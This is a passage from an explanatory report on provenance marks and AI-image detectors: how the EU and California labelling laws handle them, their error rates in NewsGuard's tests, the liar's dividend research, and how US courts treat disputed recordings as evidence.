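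The "suspected" label is almost the opposite of Microsoft's advice, because it shows everyone weak evidence. It could catch some fakes that have lost their marks. But if a platform uses a detector to look for traces, anyone who can cause a false positive can get a genuine photograph labeled "suspected". The Measures' ban on forging labels may deter a local business rival but not an anonymous account abroad.

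### Do the laws expect too much of the marks?

California requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues consider this infeasible because beginners can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones. The EU code is also ambitious. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that it requires marks to withstand both screenshots and deliberate removal.

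Both laws limit these duties to what is technically feasible, so neither strictly requires a mark that nobody knows how to make. Covington, another law firm, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines define feasibility by what current technology can do, not by what a particular provider can afford. A small company therefore could not excuse a weak watermark by citing a lack of resources, but a large one could still argue that no available watermark resists a determined attacker.

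Combining metadata with a watermark helps much more against accidental loss than against attacks. Suppose apps delete the metadata from 90% of AI pictures and ordinary edits destroy 5% of watermarks. If these losses are independent, only 4.5% of pictures lose both. But an attacker can remove the metadata every time by taking a screenshot, and the winners of the 2024 removal contest erased about 96% of the watermarks. A commercial watermark may do better than the research schemes used in that contest, but it would still have to stop the attacker almost alone.

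The laws will probably most affect people who use mainstream tools and don't try to hide it. They could make a watermark check useful for far more pictures than it is today. They will do little about a forger who runs an open model with its watermarking step deleted, and Bontcheva and colleagues, who wrote the code, did not expect forensic detectors to fill that gap. They describe these detectors as "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements, and let providers restrict the results to verified experts.

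The EU rules also do not require some of the information that would expose a reversal attack. The code only encourages providers to record what kind of edit a tool made and platforms to preserve metadata. Commenting on a draft, WITNESS (2026) asked for the record of tools and operations to be mandatory and for information that could identify a person to be private by default. The published code kept the record of edits optional.

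The unclear boundary between editing and manipulation adds to the problem. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. But DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) points out that the code doesn't settle whether removing a blemish or sharpening a picture with AI is exempt. A cautious provider may mark every edit to avoid a fine, which would put valid AI marks on many ordinary photographs. The EU's icon for deployers makes this worse, because its basic version contains only the letters "AI", and the variants for "generated" and "modified" are optional. Publishers should use the variants, since a bare "AI" would describe both an invented hospital scene and a photograph with some litter removed.

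### A decision procedure and wording for each outcome

An operator can put the checks in this order:

1. Keep the file exactly as it arrived, record its hash, and ask the sender for the original.
2. Validate any manifest, with revocation checks switched on. Decide separately whether to trust the signer and the device.
3. Run the available watermark decoders, even if the manifest is valid. If a mark leads to a stored manifest, compare that version with the file.
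4. If an AI mark appears on a supposedly real picture, look for an earlier copy and find out what changed.
5. Run a detector and weigh its score using its error rates under attack. Use the result to decide how urgently a person should investigate, and don't publish it as a verdict.
6. If a mistake would do serious harm, contact the source and look for independent evidence whatever the tools found.

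A platform can't call the source of every upload, so it should automate steps 2 and 3 and save the others for items that are spreading quickly or that could hurt someone. If a check fails because a server is unavailable, the operator should repeat it. Young and colleagues note that an attacker might overload a validation service just before a disinformation campaign, so a wave of failed checks is a reason to look more closely.

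The wording should state what the check found and leave out anything it could not establish.

| Finding | Wording for the public |
|---|---|
| Valid manifest from a trusted camera, no conflicting mark | "This file has not changed since the named device signed it. The signature does not show whether the scene was staged." |
| Valid manifest that records an AI edit | "An AI tool changed the highlighted part of this picture. Compare it with the earlier version." |
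| AI watermark, no matching manifest | "This file carries a mark from the named company's AI tools. The mark does not show how much they changed." |
| Manifest that doesn't match the file | "This copy differs from the signed file. Ordinary resaving can cause this." |
| Camera manifest and an AI watermark | "The records attached to this file conflict. We are investigating." |
| No manifest or watermark | "We found no provenance information. Many real and AI-generated files have none." |
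| Only a detector score | "We have not established whether this is authentic." |
| A check that did not finish | "We could not complete this check." |

A newsroom that has found the photographer or a second recording can write that it has confirmed the picture, as long as it explains how. Every verdict needs a date, because a signer may revoke a certificate or a company may correct its decoder after publication. The operator should then repeat the check and correct the published wording if the result has changed.

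## What evadable detectors do to public trust and evidence

Detectors that attackers can fool contribute to three harms: people believe fakes that got through, tools label authentic media as fake, and people dismiss true evidence because they know fakes exist. Liars can also point to each authentic picture that a tool wrongly flagged as a reason to doubt real evidence. A newsroom can correct a detector's mistake the next day, but by then people may have shared the picture, voted or accused someone.

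### Fakes that people believe

Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It drew hundreds of thousands of views within days. Connolly won anyway, as Gulf Today notes in its summary of Full Fact's annual report for 2026. But nobody knows whether the video kept some of her supporters at home, and a closer race might have ended differently.

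The same article reports that about 16.5 million adults in the UK, almost one in three, saw political deepfakes in the month before England's local elections in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many people believed what they saw.

A fake can also do great damage by convincing only a few officials. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that got someone indicted for something that never happened. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication.

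A sexualised fake does much of its harm even when every viewer knows it is synthetic, because it still humiliates the person it depicts. A correct label therefore helps her less than removal. If the platform removes only what its detector flags, an evasion attack keeps the picture online. If she complains, somebody can cite the detector's "real" result against her.

### Real photographs that detectors call fake

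In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how often AI image detectors mislead users when nobody is attacking the detectors. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) took 15 photographs connected with the US-Iran war from credible sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and used AI tools to make two altered versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unimportant parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by making a ship appear to sink after a missile strike. They ran all 45 pictures through five commercial detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

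| Detector | Real photographs called AI | Light edits called AI | Heavy edits called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's result on heavy edits both as nine pictures out of 15, which is 60%, and as 73%, which would be 11.)

The two detectors that never flagged a real photograph were also the worst at catching heavy edits. Sightengine's founder told NewsGuard that the company's basic model is meant to flag pictures that are fully generated or heavily edited, and that other models catch lighter changes. The detectors' results therefore seem to differ partly because they use different definitions of "AI-generated", and none of them shows how much editing triggers the label.

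The percentages are rough because they are based on only 15 photographs. A detector that wrongly flagged 18% of real photographs would still have a 5% chance of getting all 15 right, and ScamAI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. NewsGuard also used the free or cheapest version of each tool, though those are the versions a person arguing on social media is most likely to use.

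Such a person can also try several detectors and post whichever result suits them. The five tools wrongly labeled real photographs "AI-generated" ten times in total, and six of those errors came from ScamAI. Between six and ten of the 15 real photographs therefore got that label from at least one tool. Someone who wanted to discredit one of these photographs would have had a roughly even chance of finding a tool that labeled it AI-generated, without having to alter the image.

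A detector's false positive has already been used to discredit a genuine video. During the war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a clip of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Users on X shared it with a result from Hive's detector that gave a 96.9% chance of AI generation, and some claimed this proved he was dead. Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other pictures of the café confirmed the video was real. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly and caused the false result.

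Mavali and colleagues needed a computed perturbation to make Hive flag nearly half of a set of authentic photographs. The café video suggests that an ordinary filter can sometimes cause a false alarm too. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all cause false alarms, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. Witnesses who film an attack on a cheap phone and send the clip through a messaging app are therefore among the people most likely to be falsely accused of faking it.

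### Why denials become more believable

The third harm is the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named it in 2019. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, they argue that false claims of fakery become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes are, which means that teaching the public about deepfakes can help liars.

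Suppose a politician always denies a fake video and denies a real one half the time. A denial then doubles the odds that the video is fake. If 1% of such videos are fake, a denial raises the chance that this one is fake from 1% to only 2%. If 20% are fake, it raises the chance to 33%. The denial is equally strong evidence in both cases, but a reasonable viewer should doubt the video far more in the second.

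Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. At that rate, the denial would raise the chance that the footage is fake from 50% to 67%. The rate must be much lower for footage that a news agency has checked, so a viewer who applies the 50% figure to everything will reject a lot of true reporting.

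Liars can also overuse the tactic. If guilty politicians denied every real video, a denial would carry no information, and the chance in the second example would stay at 20%. That is still far above 1%, so abundant fakes would weaken the evidence even if everyone ignored the denials.

Dismissing evidence as fake is a tactic older than today's image generators. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno give several examples in their study of the liar's dividend. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". The same year, the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. In Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

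### Experiments on politicians who cry fake

Examples like these can't show whether the tactic works, because nobody knows how the public would have reacted without the denial. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an embarrassing or offensive remark. In two of the studies, some participants read a transcript and others watched the clip.

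In four of the studies, the researchers randomly varied the politician's response. One group saw no response. Another read a false claim that appealed to uncertainty, suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. A third read a false claim that blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. The politicians never made these statements, and the researchers told participants so at the end. Participants rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

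The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response. Political psychologists commonly treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Scandal and study | Claim that appealed to uncertainty | Claim that blamed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, four studies pooled | 0.17 | 0.21 |
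| Video, February 2021 | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no significant effect | 0.14 |

In the first study, about 44% of people who read about the scandal but saw no response opposed the politician. A false claim reduced that share to between 32% and 34%. This is a large effect for one short statement, though the researchers measured it in a survey minutes later, not at an election. The claims worked on people of all political leanings. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. In a separate study, calling the scandal fake gained more support than apologising and at least as much as a plain denial.

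The evidence is mixed on whether the claims work by making people doubt the scandal, as the researchers had expected. Early studies found no significant change in belief. The last study asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who believed it fell from 44% to about 35%. Some participants may have rewarded the politician for fighting back without changing their minds about what happened.

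The claims did not measurably reduce trust in the media either. Only between 23% and 33% of participants who saw no claim said they trusted the media, so a single statement may have had little room to lower trust further. The experiments can't show what years of such claims would do. In the YouGov poll for Full Fact reported by Gulf Today, 48% of the UK public said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions such as government and parliament, but people are poor judges of what caused their own distrust.

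Video evidence held up much better than text. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to believe that someone has faked a video, but they point to a flaw in the comparison. A politician in the video condition had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, while one in the text condition only had to deny a story, and a simple denial may sound more plausible.

The advantage of video may also have shrunk. The last experiment took place in November 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available. Between the first and last video studies, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and one of the claims began to work against video. The researchers caution that the 2022 elections or differences between the two samples could also explain the change. Someone should repeat the experiment now and add a condition missing from all five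 studies, in which the politician can cite a detector's "fake" verdict, as the people who disputed Netanyahu's video could.

In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gains. But the fact-checker first has to establish that the recording is real, which is hard if detectors contradict one another. All five tools in NewsGuard's test agreed on only ten of the 45 pictures.

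### What labels do to unlabelled media

A label on one item can change what people believe about others. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed participants true and false headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But compared with a control group that saw no warnings, participants rated the headlines without warnings, including the false ones, as more accurate. A second experiment found the same pattern in what people would consider sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the side effect disappeared, probably because participants no longer took a missing label as approval.

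If a detector's labels are accurate, it is rational for users to place some extra trust in unlabelled items. An attack that lowers the detector's catch rate can make that extra trust misplaced without anyone noticing, because the only change users see is fewer warnings in the feed.

General warnings about deepfakes can make people too distrustful of video. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. Those participants were more likely to call any video fake, including real ones, and were no better at telling real videos from fake ones.

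The wording of a label also matters. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, found that labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy whether it was true or false, although only about a third as much as labeling it "false" did. Many participants apparently assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. If pictures work the same way, an "AI" label on a photograph with corrected lighting will make a truthful photographer somewhat less credible. These experiments used headlines and general warnings, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react to a detector's percentage.

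### Reasons for less alarm

Sceptics argue that people usually judge a picture by more than its pixels, including who posted it, whether other cameras recorded the event and whether the story fits what they already know. Someone settled the dispute over Netanyahu's video without a detector or a signed manifest, by comparing the café with other pictures of it. Anyone can check a well-known place this way, and a forger can do little about pictures that other people have already published.

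Measured effects on elections have also been smaller than many people feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that about half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Some of the research that Schiff and colleagues review also questions whether deepfakes are more persuasive than false text. Full Fact's 2026 report, as Gulf Today summarises it, finds that people mislead more often with genuine information than with fabrications. Detectors do not help with genuine material used this way, such as a real photograph with a false caption.

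The same report gives some reason to expect change. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025. Part of the increase may reflect what the charity chose to check, but most of the evidence that elections have been largely unharmed predates the increase.

The sceptical argument is also much stronger for public events than for private disputes. Millions can compare a prime minister's café with older photographs, but few can check a voice message that one parent submits against another in a custody case. The judge may hear only two conflicting accounts of it. A Virginia state judge called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images, according to Brinsa.

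Even authentic footage may leave the main question open. CBS News reports that in February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump initially suggested that the missile could have been "somebody else's", because other countries also buy Tomahawks. Iran then released a video as evidence that the missile was American. Viewers had to decide whether the video was real, whether it showed that strike, and who had fired. A detector addresses only the first question, and its error rate on compressed war footage makes its result weak evidence even for that. If the public gives up on working out who fired, that harms the families of the dead.

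### How a recording becomes evidence in court

Courts have procedures for disputes over whether a recording is authentic. In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) requires the party offering an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what they claim (quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, 2025). This is a low bar. A neighbour who films an assault can usually meet it by testifying that she made the recording and that it shows what she saw. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe her, and the jury then decides whether to believe her.

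The low bar made sense when a convincing forgery took skill and money. It is more worrying now because an honest witness can be wrong about a recording. If someone clones a man's voice, his sister may sincerely testify that the voice is his.

Courts handle the liar's dividend better than social media does, because a lawyer can't claim without basis that everything might be fake. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson*, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it with the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a court overturned a verdict after a defence lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

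Canada has taken a similar approach. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes non-binding guidance that advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration. The guidance refers to *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

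### Detector results as expert evidence

A party that wants to use a detector's result at a US federal trial normally calls an expert, whose testimony must satisfy Rule 702. The party must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method independently and what its error rate is.

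Many current detectors would struggle to pass. ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy but wrongly flagged 40% of NewsGuard's real war photographs. AI or Not's 98.9% figure comes from its own evaluation on an academic dataset. A general accuracy figure is weak support for a conclusion about one compressed phone video, so an expert should be able to give error rates for similar files. The expert also has to explain to the jury why a score of 96.9% does not mean a 96.9% chance that the video is fake.

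In litigation, each side has a motive to tamper, so the detector's error rate under attack is the one that matters, and ordinary validation studies don't measure it. A party offering a forged recording might have perturbed it to look authentic, while a party disputing a genuine recording might have tested a perturbed copy that looks fake to the detector. An expert should therefore test the original file, record its hash, note the detector's version and threshold, and let the opposing expert repeat the test.

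A party may also try to avoid the expert requirement, for example by having a paralegal upload a video to a detector and print the result. Nobody can cross-examine the software, and Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply because the paralegal offers no expert opinion and the software is not a witness.

### Where the proposed US rules stand

Federal rulemakers have drafted one rule for this gap and another for deepfakes. Neither is in force.

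Proposed Rule 707 would apply the conditions of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, released it for public comment in August 2025. Many commenters found the rule's original term, "machine-generated" evidence, too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI evidence was already appearing in criminal cases without experts.

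The revised draft of May 2026 refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It also normally requires an expert to explain how the system works, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Under the accompanying note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether outsiders have evaluated it and whether its output is reproducible. These questions are also worth putting to a detector vendor outside court. In June the committee's parent body decided not to act on the rule and sent it back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer.

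Draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, has two steps. A party that claims generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The neighbour's testimony about her video would then ordinarily no longer be enough.

The first step protects her from baseless accusations. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight facts that could satisfy it, which Brinsa summarises. They include odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. None of the eight is a detector's verdict, and several also occur in genuine recordings, since messaging apps routinely strip metadata and compress videos.

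Brinsa concludes that courts will increasingly rely on a file's recorded history, which often belongs to a company. This is a fair concern about footage stored on a platform or in a cloud service, but the neighbour is in a better position if she still has the phone with the original file on it.

The draft has two other weaknesses:

- It covers only fabrication by generative AI. An earlier version from 2024 covered any "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. A challenger may be able to show that a recording is false without knowing which software made it, as in the Texas case.
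- It would not have prevented the Texas indictment, because most federal evidence rules don't apply to grand juries. A defendant who can't afford a forensic expert may also find the first step hard to meet at trial.

The committee has held the draft in reserve because so few cases have come up. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed (under 2%) had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. The count misses any fakes that nobody questioned. The survey also left out state courts, which hear nearly all family cases.

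On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel of specialists in Boston. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the judges she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on provenance or watermarking, so they know the technology well, but their employers have an interest in courts relying on those systems. Anderson conceded that watermarks will never be completely reliable.

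The warnings have not produced a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking amid disputes over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI. For now, federal judges must handle deepfake claims under the existing rules, including Rule 901(a), which sets a low bar for authenticating evidence.
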